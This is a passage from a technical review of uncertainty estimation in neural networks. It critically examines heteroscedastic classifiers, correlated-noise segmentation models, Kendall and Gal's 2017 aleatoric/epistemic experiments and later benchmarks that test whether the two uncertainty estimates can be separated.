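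The number of draws mattered less than the theory suggests. HET reached 79.3 percent with 10,000 draws, 79.1 with 100 and 78.5 with one. Training with a single draw does not reward predicting noise, so the gain over 76.7 percent probably has another cause, perhaps that randomly disturbing the logits may reduce overfitting. With independent noise, a formula that approximates the average without draws reached 78.2 percent, compared with 78.7 for sampling.

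The learned covariances link classes that people also confuse. The strongest average covariance on ImageNet, −0.46, was between partridge and ruffed grouse, and the French bulldog and the Boston terrier had 0.27. All ten of the strongest pairs either look alike or often appear together. The sign of a single entry means little, because adding 0.5 to every entry of the matrix only adds the same random shift to every logit. This changes no prediction, but it turns −0.46 into 0.04.

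HET's size grows with the number of classes. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet-21k, it adds 88 percent to the parameter count. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, moved the noise to the features just before the logits, in a version called HET-XL:

p = average over ε′ of softmax( Wᵀ (φ(x) + ε′(x)) )

The vector φ holds this network's 2,048 features, and the weight matrix W turns them into logits. The noise ε′ has one value per feature instead of one per class. If two classes have similar columns in W, noise in the features changes their logits in similar ways, so their noise is correlated without any extra parameters for the pair. HET-XL makes the network only 8 percent larger and learns the temperature during training. Its accuracy was 48.6 percent, compared with 47.5 for HET and 46.1 for the ordinary classifier. With a Vision Transformer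 on the same data, accuracy was 47.4 percent for HET-XL and 47.2 without learned noise.

These classifiers cover only the noise in the data. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) treats HET this way and handles uncertainty about the model separately. In its ImageNet experiments, a single ordinary 50-layer network had an accuracy of 76.1 percent. One HET network and an ensemble of four ordinary networks each had 77.5 percent, and an ensemble of four HET networks had 79.5 percent. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that learned noise and ensembling help in different ways. However, accuracy alone cannot show that their uncertainty estimates measure different things.

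### Correlated noise between pixels

In segmentation, independent noise is unrealistic across pixels as well as across classes. An uncertain patch may be all pedestrian or all background, but independent draws give its pixels a mixture of both labels. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) explains that spatially consistent predictions require noise correlated over the whole image.

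Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, place one Gaussian over all the logits of an image, with a covariance of the same low-rank form as HET's. Here the rows of the low-rank factor stand for every combination of pixel and class. The network outputs three maps instead of one, and a single pass is enough for any number of draws. The loss for a whole image is

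L = −log [ (1/M) Σₘ exp( Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ) ]

where η⁽ᵐ⁾ is draw m of the complete logit map and i runs over the pixels. Kendall and Gal average the draws separately for each pixel, so any draw can account for any pixel. Here the sum over pixels is inside the average, so a draw counts only if it fits the whole label map at once, and the network has to learn which pixels change together.

A small experiment compared independent and correlated noise. The data were a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely label maps. The first third was always on, the last third always off, and the middle third on in one map and off in the other. Both versions of the network located the uncertain pixels. Independent noise gave speckled samples and a log-likelihood of −4.87, while correlated noise gave samples that matched the two real maps and a log-likelihood of −0.93.

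A perfect model for this problem gives each map a probability of one half, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. A model with independent pixels has to give each of the seven middle pixels a probability of one half separately, so its best log-likelihood is −4.85. An ordinary softmax can also reach −4.85, so independent noise brought no benefit.

Monteiro and colleagues then used lung scans in which four radiologists had outlined possible nodules. They trained each network on one radiologist's outline per image and compared its samples with all four outlines. Diversity is the average mismatch between two samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower distance between the network's samples and the radiologists' outlines is better.

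| Network | Distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No learned noise | 0.698 | 0.000 |
| Independent noise | 0.734 | 0.001 |
| Correlated noise | 0.365 | 0.399 |

The diversity among the radiologists was also 0.399. With independent noise, the learned variance nearly vanished, probably because it could not lower the best possible loss, while the error from using only 20 draws raised the loss. Training on all four outlines raised the diversity with correlated noise to 0.609, so the network exaggerated the radiologists' disagreement, although the distance fell to 0.225.

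Training with correlated noise can also be unstable. In the 21-pixel experiment, the ideal covariance of the middle pixels is infinite, and the learned covariance grew so fast that it overflowed. Monteiro and colleagues trained the mean first and stopped training before the overflow. For brain scans, they masked out the air around the head, where the covariance would also have overflowed.

The low-rank form is limited because, as *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) proves, the effective rank of the covariance grows more slowly than the rank the designer chooses. The paper replaces the fixed Gaussian with a flow, a learned sequence of transformations that turns simple noise into complex patterns, so the designer doesn't need to choose a rank in advance.

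### Reading two uncertainties from the logits

A classifier with noisy logits and dropout predicts a mean logit and a variance for each class on every pass. One way to separate the two uncertainties is to apply the formula for depth to each logit. The average of the predicted variances is then the aleatoric part, and the variance of the mean logit across passes is the epistemic part.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this the Gaussian-logits method. It gives two numbers per class in logit units, which are hard to interpret. Suppose one pass produces the logits 3 and 1 and another produces 5 and 3. The epistemic variance is 1 for each class, yet both passes give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12. The same disagreement can also matter a great deal or hardly at all. If the gap between two classes is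 −2 on one pass and 2 on the next, the predicted class changes. If it is 8 and then 12, the probability stays above 0.999, but the variance of the gap is 4 in both cases.

To get one number per pixel or image, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori average the mean logits over all passes, add noise with either the aleatoric or the epistemic variance, and apply the averaged softmax from the loss. The entropy of the resulting probabilities is the uncertainty:

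H_ale = entropy of the average softmax, using the aleatoric variance

H_epi = entropy of the average softmax, using the epistemic variance

They caution that these two entropies do not add up to the total. Both also include the entropy of the mean logits. In the example with a gap of 2, suppose all dropout passes agree exactly and the aleatoric noise on the gap has a standard deviation of 2. The aleatoric entropy is then 0.53, but the epistemic entropy is 0.37 instead of zero. With equal mean logits, the epistemic entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 even when the passes agree.

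### Reading two uncertainties from the probabilities

The information-theoretic method uses only the class probabilities pₜ from each pass:

entropy of the average pₜ = average entropy of the pₜ + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much knowing the right weights would tell about the label. It is zero when all passes give the same probabilities. For two classes and two passes:

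| Probabilities on the two passes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in both rows, so the total uncertainty cannot distinguish passes that contradict each other from passes that all predict 50/50. Splitting the total into aleatoric and epistemic parts does distinguish them. The two parts sum exactly to the total and need no variance head, so the split works with any classifier that has dropout or an ensemble.

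If the classifier has noisy logits, each pass's probabilities must be averaged over the logit noise before the epistemic part is computed. Treating every noisy draw as a separate pass puts the logit noise into the epistemic part. In the example with a gap of 2, the epistemic estimate would then be about 0.18 even though the weights never changed.

Kendall and Gal did not use this identity in their 2017 paper, though it is often attributed to that paper. They reported aleatoric uncertainty as an entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the logits, which have different units and cannot be added or compared. Houlsby and colleagues had used the mutual information in 2011 to choose which examples to label, and Depeweg and colleagues used the subtraction in 2018 to separate the two uncertainties. For a network that has only dropout, Kendall and Gal suggest the entropy of the averaged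 probabilities as a summary, which is the total uncertainty in the information-theoretic split.

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, describe the entropy split as the most widely used but list objections to it. One is that mutual information, the epistemic part of the split, is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the first of two classes. The total entropy is 0.693 and the average entropy is 0.5, so the epistemic part is only 0.193. If half of the passes instead give probability 1 to one class and half give it to the other, the epistemic part is 0.693.

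The total uncertainty also has a fixed maximum, which is 0.693 for two classes. As de Jong and colleagues point out, when the aleatoric estimate reaches this maximum, the epistemic estimate must be zero. That is correct for a network that has learned from many examples that an image is ambiguous. But a network that has learned nothing may also give both classes 0.5 on every pass, and the split would then count all its ignorance as noise in the data.

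Grünefeld and colleagues prefer to apply the law of total variance to each class separately:

variance of the label = average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) + variance of pₜ

For the contradictory passes above, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. The epistemic share is therefore 64 percent, compared with 53 percent under the entropy split. Bayesian SegNet had already mapped this epistemic term.

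## What the 2017 experiments measured

Kendall and Gal tested their method on two segmentation tasks and two depth tasks. For each task they compared a baseline network with three variants, which added a variance output, dropout at test time, or both. They then trained on less data and tested on unfamiliar images to check whether the two uncertainty estimates changed as their definitions imply.

### Networks and photographs

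For three of the tasks, Kendall and Gal used their own reimplementation of a DenseNet for dense prediction, which has 103 layers and 9.4 million weights according to their conference poster. They trained it on 224 by 224 pixel crops, four at a time, and then fine-tuned it on whole images, one at a time. For the fourth task, segmentation of indoor scenes, they used an existing network called DeepLab-LargeFOV. For the variants with dropout, they averaged 50 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.2 in DenseNet.

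The images came from three datasets:

- CamVid has 367 training images and 233 test images of road scenes by day and at dusk, with 11 classes.
- NYUv2 has 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, with 40 classes for segmentation and measured depths for the depth task.
- Make3D has 400 training images and 134 test images of outdoor scenes, with depths from a laser scanner. Only pixels nearer than 70 metres count toward the scores.

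### Accuracy with and without uncertainty

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator assigned to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned to it. A network's score is the average over the classes, given here as a percentage.

| Network | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | NYUv2 pixel accuracy |
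|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 70.1 |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 67.4 | 37.1 | 70.4 |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 67.2 | 36.7 | 70.2 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 70.6 |

Modeling both uncertainties adds 0.4 points on CamVid and 0.8 on NYUv2. The variance output accounts for most of each gain. Dropout sampling adds only 0.1 or 0.2 points and requires 50 passes per image.

For depth, the relative error is the average error as a fraction of the measured depth. The last column shows how many pixels have a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth.

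| Network | Make3D relative error | Make3D RMSE (metres) | NYUv2 relative error | NYUv2 RMSE (metres) | NYUv2 pixels within 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.167 | 3.92 | 0.117 | 0.517 | 80.2% |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 0.149 | 3.93 | 0.112 | 0.508 | 81.6% |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 0.162 | 3.87 | 0.114 | 0.512 | 81.1% |
| With both | 0.149 | 4.08 | 0.110 | 0.506 | 81.7% |

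On NYUv2, the network with both uncertainties improves on the baseline in all three measures, reducing the relative error by 6 percent and the RMSE by 2 percent. On Make3D, it reduces the relative error by 11 percent but increases the RMSE by 4 percent.

Loss attenuation may explain part of this disagreement. An error of 1 metre is a relative error of 20 percent at a distance of 5 metres but 2 percent at 50 metres, whereas the RMSE counts both errors equally. Kendall and Gal found higher aleatoric uncertainty at large distances, so their loss gives distant pixels less weight. The network can then improve on near pixels, which matter most for the relative error, without improving on far ones, which tend to have the largest errors in metres. This fits the result for the network with only a variance output, whose RMSE hardly changed. It does not explain why the network with both kinds of uncertainty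 had a higher RMSE than either of the others.

Kendall and Gal describe their results as a new state of the art on segmentation and depth benchmarks. Their baselines had already beaten the earlier methods they list, on IoU for both segmentation tasks and on relative error and RMSE for both depth tasks. On NYUv2 segmentation, the best earlier IoU was 34.1. The DeepLab baseline improved on that by 2.4 points, and modeling uncertainty added another 0.8. Kendall and Gal claim a gain of 1 to 3 percent for their method, but the gain varies. On CamVid it is 0.6 percent of the baseline's score, and on Make3D the RMSE got worse.

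### How much a gain of 0.4 points can carry

Kendall and Gal give one score per network, without repeated runs or error bars. Retraining a network with a different random seed usually changes its score a little, so a small gap between two single runs may be due to chance.

*LUMA* (2026), a benchmark of segmentation networks, measured this spread across three seeds. The standard deviation of the IoU averaged 0.11 points on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 0.49 points on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. At these levels, two runs of the same setup differ by more than 0.3 points on Cityscapes, or 1.4 on ADE20K, only about one time in twenty.

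The 0.4-point gain on CamVid would just pass the Cityscapes threshold, but CamVid has about an eighth as many training images as Cityscapes, which may make its scores less stable. The 0.8-point gain on NYUv2 would pass the Cityscapes threshold but not the ADE20K one. The 0.1- and 0.2-point gains from dropout would pass neither.

Changing the seed also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of data, which is larger. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues retrained networks 200 times for each source of randomness on five tasks, including segmentation (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Resampling the training data changed the scores most, and the variance from different starting weights was generally less than half as large. The total variation was of the same order as typical published improvements, so a gain measured on 233 test images might not hold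 on a different set of 233.

Comparisons between papers are even less certain. *Efficient Ensemble Model Generation for Uncertainty Estimation with Bayesian Approximation in Segmentation* (2020) reimplemented the same DenseNet and got an IoU of 66.4 on CamVid, compared with 66.9 in the original DenseNet paper and 67.1 in Kendall and Gal's. This 0.7-point range is wider than the whole gain from modeling uncertainty, although Kendall and Gal avoid the problem in their own comparison by using one implementation throughout.

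The best evidence that the gains are real is that the networks rank in the same order on CamVid, NYUv2 segmentation and NYUv2 depth. From worst to best, they are baseline, epistemic, aleatoric and both combined. If the order were random and the results independent, the second and third tasks would have a 1 in 576 chance of both matching the first. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the baseline and the epistemic (dropout) variant may be a single trained network run in two ways. Still, the variance output probably helps a little, though the sizes of the individual gains remain uncertain.

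### Finding the errors

Kendall and Gal next checked whether high uncertainty coincides with mistakes. They discarded the most uncertain pixels in steps and measured accuracy on the rest. On CamVid and Make3D, accuracy rose steadily as they discarded more pixels, with either the aleatoric or the epistemic estimate.

The two curves were very similar. Kendall and Gal conclude that the two uncertainties rank pixels similarly, and that when a network models only one, it tends to compensate for the other. This is plausible because a variance output trained alone also accounts for the network's own mistakes, and predictions under different dropout masks can vary more where the labels are noisy.

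The result casts some doubt on the claim that the two uncertainty estimates measure different things, but it doesn't refute it. Each curve came from a network that modeled only one uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show how similar the two maps are inside the combined network. The curves can also be similar when the rankings differ, because two estimates can each place the same share of errors among their most uncertain pixels while choosing different pixels.

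Calibration did distinguish the estimates. For segmentation, Kendall and Gal grouped the predicted probabilities into bins and compared each bin with the share of its predictions that were right. For depth, they counted how often errors fell inside intervals of different widths. In a PhD thesis, Kendall gives the mean squared gap between the stated and observed values. Its square root is a typical gap in percentage points:

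| Network | CamVid, typical gap | Make3D, typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.1 | none |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 5.2 | 17.6 |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| With both | 4.6 | not reported |

On CamVid, only the networks with a variance output were better calibrated than the baseline. Dropout alone made calibration worse, although Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the combination all improved it. On Make3D, calibration was much worse with the variance output alone than with dropout alone. A practitioner who wanted to model only one uncertainty, and chose by calibration, would therefore pick aleatoric for CamVid and epistemic for Make3D.

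### Training on a quarter, half and all of the data

Kendall and Gal tested the decomposition most directly by varying the amount of training data, which by definition should affect only the epistemic estimate. They trained on a quarter, half and all of each training set, and averaged each uncertainty over all pixels in the test images. For depth, both estimates are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric estimate is an entropy and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the logits, reported in thousandths.

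| Training data | Score on the test set | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, quarter | RMSE 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | RMSE 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, all | RMSE 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| CamVid, quarter | IoU 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, half | IoU 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| CamVid, all | IoU 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |

In the depth results, epistemic variance falls by 64 percent and aleatoric variance stays within a range of about 7 percent, as expected from their definitions.

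For segmentation, epistemic variance again falls each time the training set grows, by 31 percent in total. Aleatoric entropy rises by 47 percent between a quarter and half of the data, then falls by 29 percent. Kendall and Gal describe it as relatively constant, and it does end near its starting value, but the rise is proportionally larger than the total fall in epistemic variance. Each row comes from a single run, so this change may be due to chance, and chance could then also explain some of the epistemic trend.

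The constant aleatoric variance on Make3D does not prove that the network found the true noise, which is unknown for these images. The network learns to predict variance from its errors on the training images, so if it fit small and large training sets equally closely, the predicted variance would stay constant even if it were far too low.

The predicted variance seems to have been too low. An RMSE of 3.87 metres is a mean squared error of 15 square metres. If the variances are also in square metres, the aleatoric and epistemic terms add up to 3.3, about a fifth of the squared error they should predict. A few very large errors could explain part of the shortfall. But the variances include the pixels beyond 70 metres, where Make3D has no depth labels. Kendall and Gal note that these distances dominate the epistemic signal, so the total for the pixels that count toward the RMSE is probably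 even smaller.

It is also unclear which network produced the Make3D numbers. The RMSE of 3.87 comes from the network with dropout only, while the network with both uncertainties scored 4.08. A dropout-only network has no variance output, so the two variances may come from different networks. Their sizes also suggest this. A variance output trained together with dropout should absorb the spread between dropout passes, so the aleatoric term should be at least as large as the epistemic one on images like the training set. Here it is about a sixth as large. Overfitting could also cause this, but if the variances do come from two networks, the Make3D test does not show that one network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

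The segmentation scores also weaken one of Kendall and Gal's explanations. They attribute the small benefit of dropout sampling on CamVid to the large amount of data, which would leave little epistemic uncertainty. Yet training on all of CamVid instead of half still raised the IoU by 4.6 points, and epistemic variance was still falling. CamVid has about 63 million labelled training pixels, but they come from only 367 images, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Two years earlier, Kendall and colleagues had measured gains of 2 to 3 percent from 50 dropout passes on other segmentation networks, so the small gain in 2017 may depend more on the network than on the amount of data.

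### Unfamiliar images

Kendall and Gal also trained one network on Make3D and another on CamVid, then ran both on NYUv2. The training images showed only outdoor scenes, whereas NYUv2 shows rooms and furniture.

| Training data | Aleatoric, familiar images | Aleatoric, NYUv2 | Epistemic, familiar images | Epistemic, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, quarter | 0.506 | 0.388 | 7.73 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | 0.485 | 0.461 | 2.78 | 4.87 |
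| CamVid, quarter | 0.106 | 0.247 | 1.96 | 10.9 |
| CamVid, all | 0.111 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 11.8 |

The epistemic estimate is higher on the indoor images in every row. For the network trained on all of CamVid, it is almost nine times as high.

Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such images. Their depth results support this, but their segmentation results contradict it, because aleatoric entropy more than doubles for both CamVid networks. For the network trained on all the data, it rises from 0.111 to 0.264. The claim appears in the paper, on their poster and in Kendall's thesis.

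In the published reviews of the Kendall and Gal paper, one anonymous reviewer asked why aleatoric variance fell by about 20 percent in the depth test and roughly doubled in the segmentation test. The final paper has no explanation for either change. Another reviewer accepted the claim as experimentally confirmed.

The fall in the depth test may be correct. Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty grows with distance, and rooms are only a few metres deep, so a network might reasonably predict less noise indoors. The rise in the segmentation test is harder to defend. CamVid's classes include road, sky and car, so most pixels in a bedroom have no correct label among them, and the predicted ambiguity cannot come from annotators disagreeing about how to label a bed. A more likely cause is that the aleatoric entropy includes the entropy of the mean logits, which also rises when the network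 recognises nothing.

Both tests support a weaker version of the claim, since the epistemic estimate responds more strongly to unfamiliar images than the aleatoric one does. However, the ratios for segmentation are not strictly comparable, because entropy has a maximum (2.4 for 11 classes) and logit variance does not.

The depth network trained on all of Make3D has a lower epistemic variance on unfamiliar indoor photographs (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of Make3D has on familiar images (7.73). A threshold for flagging unfamiliar images therefore has to be set separately for each network. These variances are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show how many individual images a threshold would sort correctly. The variances of familiar and unfamiliar images may overlap.

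The segmentation network was trained on street scenes, but its predictions for images of bedrooms generally varied little across 50 passes. The average variance was 0.0118, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11 logits. For a pixel with two equally likely classes and independent logits, that changes the probability by only about 4 percentage points between passes, compared with about 1 point on familiar images. Some pixels must have varied more than the average.

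### Uncertainty that neither estimate covers

All three reviewers were positive. The one who had accepted the result on unfamiliar images raised the most substantial objection, which was that Kendall and Gal had left out a source of error. Training almost never reaches the true minimum of a deep network's loss. The reviewer called the remaining gap numerical uncertainty and expected that it could be a dominant source of error. The reviewer counted it as epistemic uncertainty, a term that Kendall and Gal limit to doubt about the model. The reviewer concluded that the question in the paper's title was "not really answered" and limited the rating for that reason.

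Dropout sampling does not address the reviewer's objection, because all 50 passes use the network from a single training run. Jain and Bates found that random seeds have a larger effect than the data sample, which supports the objection because the seeds affect the final weights.

The reviewer who had asked about the aleatoric changes also asked about datasets in which some categories have few examples. More data overall may not help with a rare category, and the epistemic estimate for it might be unreliable. Kendall's thesis includes results from the earlier Bayesian SegNet that partly address this. On CamVid, rare classes such as signs and cyclists had much higher uncertainty than common ones. They also had lower accuracy, so their uncertainty may have been high because they were difficult rather than because they were rare. The comparison also doesn't show whether the uncertainty was epistemic.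 Testing that would require varying the amount of data and the label noise independently, as later researchers did with image classifiers.

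## Whether the two estimates separate in image classification

Researchers have no ground truth for the aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty of a photograph, so any test of whether the two estimates separate needs a proxy for each. Some image datasets record how different people labelled the same picture, and their disagreement can serve as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers can also increase aleatoric uncertainty by scrambling class labels, or epistemic uncertainty by withholding training images.

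### What the two terms refer to

A stand-in is only as good as the definition behind it, and the definitions vary. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, use Kendall and Gal's own wording to show that "aleatoric uncertainty" has at least four meanings:

- the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited training data
- the randomness in how the training labels came about
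- the randomness in the labels used for evaluation
- the average entropy of the predictions across sampled weights

"Epistemic uncertainty" can likewise mean the drop in entropy with unlimited data, the spread of the distribution over weights, or the mutual information between the weights and the label. These quantities can differ even within one experiment. For example, each ImageNet training photograph has a single label, while the test described below uses the votes of several annotators.

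Bickford Smith and colleagues treat both parts of the entropy split from the section on classification as estimates. Mutual information estimates how much entropy unlimited data would remove, and average entropy estimates how much would remain. These estimates can be poor when data are scarce. In the earlier example of complete ignorance about two classes, mutual information was only 0.193 out of a total entropy of 0.693. If all such images belong to the first class, unlimited data would remove all 0.693, more than three times the estimate. In simulations with simple models, the estimation error shrank as the number of training examples grew from 1 to 1,000.

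Mutual information is a common way to choose which examples to label next. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, it worked better for this than total entropy did, although total entropy was closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information mainly reflects how much the model would learn about its weights from the next example. Success at choosing examples is therefore weak evidence that mutual information measures reducible uncertainty.

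### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation at a larger scale. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran eighteen on ImageNet, leaving out one that was unstable there. Each method started from a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet and was trained for 50 more passes over the training set, with five random seeds.

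Twelve of the methods give several sets of class probabilities per image, so the entropy split applies to them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the two estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the correlation is close to 0.99, the second estimate adds almost nothing to the ranking from the first.

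Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which gives a network less experience with ambiguous images. To find out how much correlation this causes, Mucsányi and colleagues used a related split, the Bregman decomposition, and compared each model's epistemic estimate with the disagreement among human annotators. The correlations were at most 0.45, so they attribute any correlation beyond that to the formulas. The 0.45 may be too low, however, because annotators agree completely on many images, and a handful of votes is a noisy measure of ambiguity, which usually weakens correlations.

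When the benchmark splits the uncertainty, it treats the noisy draws of two methods, HET and HET-XL, as separate passes. This counts their learned label noise as epistemic, which also raises the correlation between the two estimates.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested each part of the split on the other part's task, and their result does not depend on how strongly the true uncertainties are correlated. The epistemic task was to tell clean photographs from ones with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, strong enough to lower accuracy by 27 percent. The aleatoric part was almost always better at this than the epistemic part. The epistemic part also did well at the aleatoric task, which was to predict annotator disagreement.

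Corrupting images is an imperfect way to test epistemic uncertainty, because a blurred photograph is unfamiliar but also contains less information. A correct aleatoric estimate should therefore rise too. This could explain why the aleatoric part detects corruption, but not why the epistemic part, which is meant for unfamiliar inputs, does worse.

Mucsányi and colleagues did find a pair of estimates with little overlap. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class. Its score was almost unrelated to annotator disagreement, and its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary classifier was only 0.15. It was also the best detector of corrupted photographs, but it had learned from examples with exactly this strength of corruption. When the corruption was one level stronger, ensembles did better, and at the two strongest levels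 the Mahalanobis method did worse than the ordinary classifier. The low correlation therefore came from a detector specialised for one strength of corruption.

### How the Kendall and Gal classifier did

The benchmark includes the Kendall and Gal classifier under the name HetClassNN. The classifier runs 30 dropout passes at test time and averages over the logit noise within each pass, which keeps the noise from directly affecting the epistemic estimate.

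On the individual tasks, this classifier was not among the leaders that Mucsányi and colleagues single out:

- **Detecting corrupted photographs.** The score is the chance that a random corrupted photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random clean one. The worst method scored 0.675. Among the twelve methods with several predictions per image, the best was a shallow ensemble, which is one trunk with several output layers.
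- **Predicting annotator disagreement.** Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Mahalanobis was the conspicuous exception, at the low end.
- **Predicting its own mistakes.** Most methods were within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier. Two methods that learn a whole distribution over class probabilities did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers.
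- **Declining to answer.** Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91 on average accuracy as the most uncertain images were removed, and only a few beat the ordinary classifier.
- **Calibration.** Two methods that adjust their probabilities on held-out images improved drastically on the ordinary classifier.

These scores favor every method that makes several predictions per image, because Mucsányi and colleagues used whichever of fourteen ways to turn the predictions into one number worked best for the task. So a good detection score for HetClassNN would not show that the variance Kendall and Gal call epistemic produced it.

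In another experiment, closer to the 2017 test of data size, Mucsányi and colleagues trained the classifier from scratch on subsets of CIFAR-10 and averaged its estimates over the test images.

| Training data | Aleatoric (average entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) | Epistemic (variance of the probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.184 | 0.109 | 0.00603 |
| 50 percent | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.00261 |
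| 100 percent | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.00186 |

Both epistemic estimates fall by 69 percent from the first row to the last. The aleatoric estimate should stay constant, but it falls by 57 percent, and almost all of that drop occurs between 10 and 50 percent of the data. Between 50 and 100 percent of the data, mutual information falls by 28 percent and average entropy by 2 percent, as their definitions require. The separation is therefore worst with little data, when a practitioner would most want to know whether more images would help.

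The method is also slow. Processing a batch of ImageNet images took an average of 2.29 seconds, compared with 0.48 for an ensemble of five and 0.06 for an ordinary classifier.

### Changing one source at a time

Correlation between the two estimates may be the wrong measure of whether they separate. De Jong and colleagues argue that if the true uncertainties rise and fall together across a dataset, accurate estimates of them must too. They also point out that a method can look good when each estimate is checked only against its own source of uncertainty. For example, a method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would track both sources without separating them.

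Their standard therefore requires each estimate to follow its own source of uncertainty (consistency) and not respond to the other source (orthogonality). Orthogonality matters because the remedies differ. If an image clearly shows an object unfamiliar to the model, a person may be able to name it. If something blocks the view, a person cannot help, but a new picture might.

They tested this by manipulating one source while trying to hold the other still:

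1. To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the data. Smaller sets got proportionally more passes, so that the networks would not underfit.
2. To change aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0 and 100 percent of the training examples, in steps of 10 percent.

They did this with CIFAR-10, clothing images, wine measurements and brain recordings, and repeated every run five times. The networks used 50 dropout passes, 50 DropConnect passes, Flipout or an ensemble of ten. For each network, they compared the entropy split with the Gaussian-logits decomposition, which is based on Kendall and Gal's classifier.

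The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) summarises the outcome. It uses the correlation ρ between an estimate, averaged over the test set, and the network's error rate as one source changes:

UDE = ¼ · ( |ρ(a, noise) − 1| + |ρ(e, size) − 1| + |ρ(a, size)| + |ρ(e, noise)| )

Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, "noise" is the label experiment and "size" is the data experiment. Perfect separation scores 0. A method that gave the total uncertainty as both estimates would score about 0.5, because the first two terms would be near 0 and the other two near 1. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

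| Source of the samples | Gaussian logits | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.434 |

On average, the Gaussian-logits decomposition does worse than using total uncertainty for both estimates, with every sampling method. The version with dropout, which is closest to the 2017 method, has the highest error in the table. On CIFAR-10, the decomposition's epistemic estimate did not fall consistently as the training set grew, and both of its estimates rose when de Jong and colleagues shuffled more labels. With the entropy split, epistemic uncertainty stayed fairly steady under label noise and fell with more data.

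Part of this failure comes from how de Jong and colleagues compute the two estimates from the logits. They convert each variance into the entropy of an averaged softmax, which includes the entropy of the mean logits (see the section on classification). Shuffled labels push the mean logits together, so the "epistemic" entropy rises even if the passes agree as closely as before. Kendall and Gal reported the variance of the logits itself, which does not have this problem. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the entropy version of Gaussian logits but weaker evidence against Kendall and Gal's logit variance.

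A simple counting model shows why mutual information should stay flat under label noise. Suppose the model has seen 100 similar images from two classes and estimates the probability p of one class by counting. The variance of that estimate is about p(1 − p)/100, and mutual information is approximately this variance divided by 2p(1 − p). Mutual information is therefore about 0.005 whether the labels are 90 percent one class or evenly split, but the variance rises from 0.0009 to 0.0025. Mutual information is the better choice for a user who wants an epistemic measure unaffected by label noise, although the larger variance is also right, since noisy labels make the probability harder to estimate.

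The aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data under both decompositions. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, it generally rose with more data, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues saw the opposite. The training schedule may explain the difference. A network trained with a hundred times as many passes over a tiny training set can memorise it and become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of its predictions. Without the extra passes, it may underfit and give uncertain predictions.

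### An ensemble that isolates one of the two

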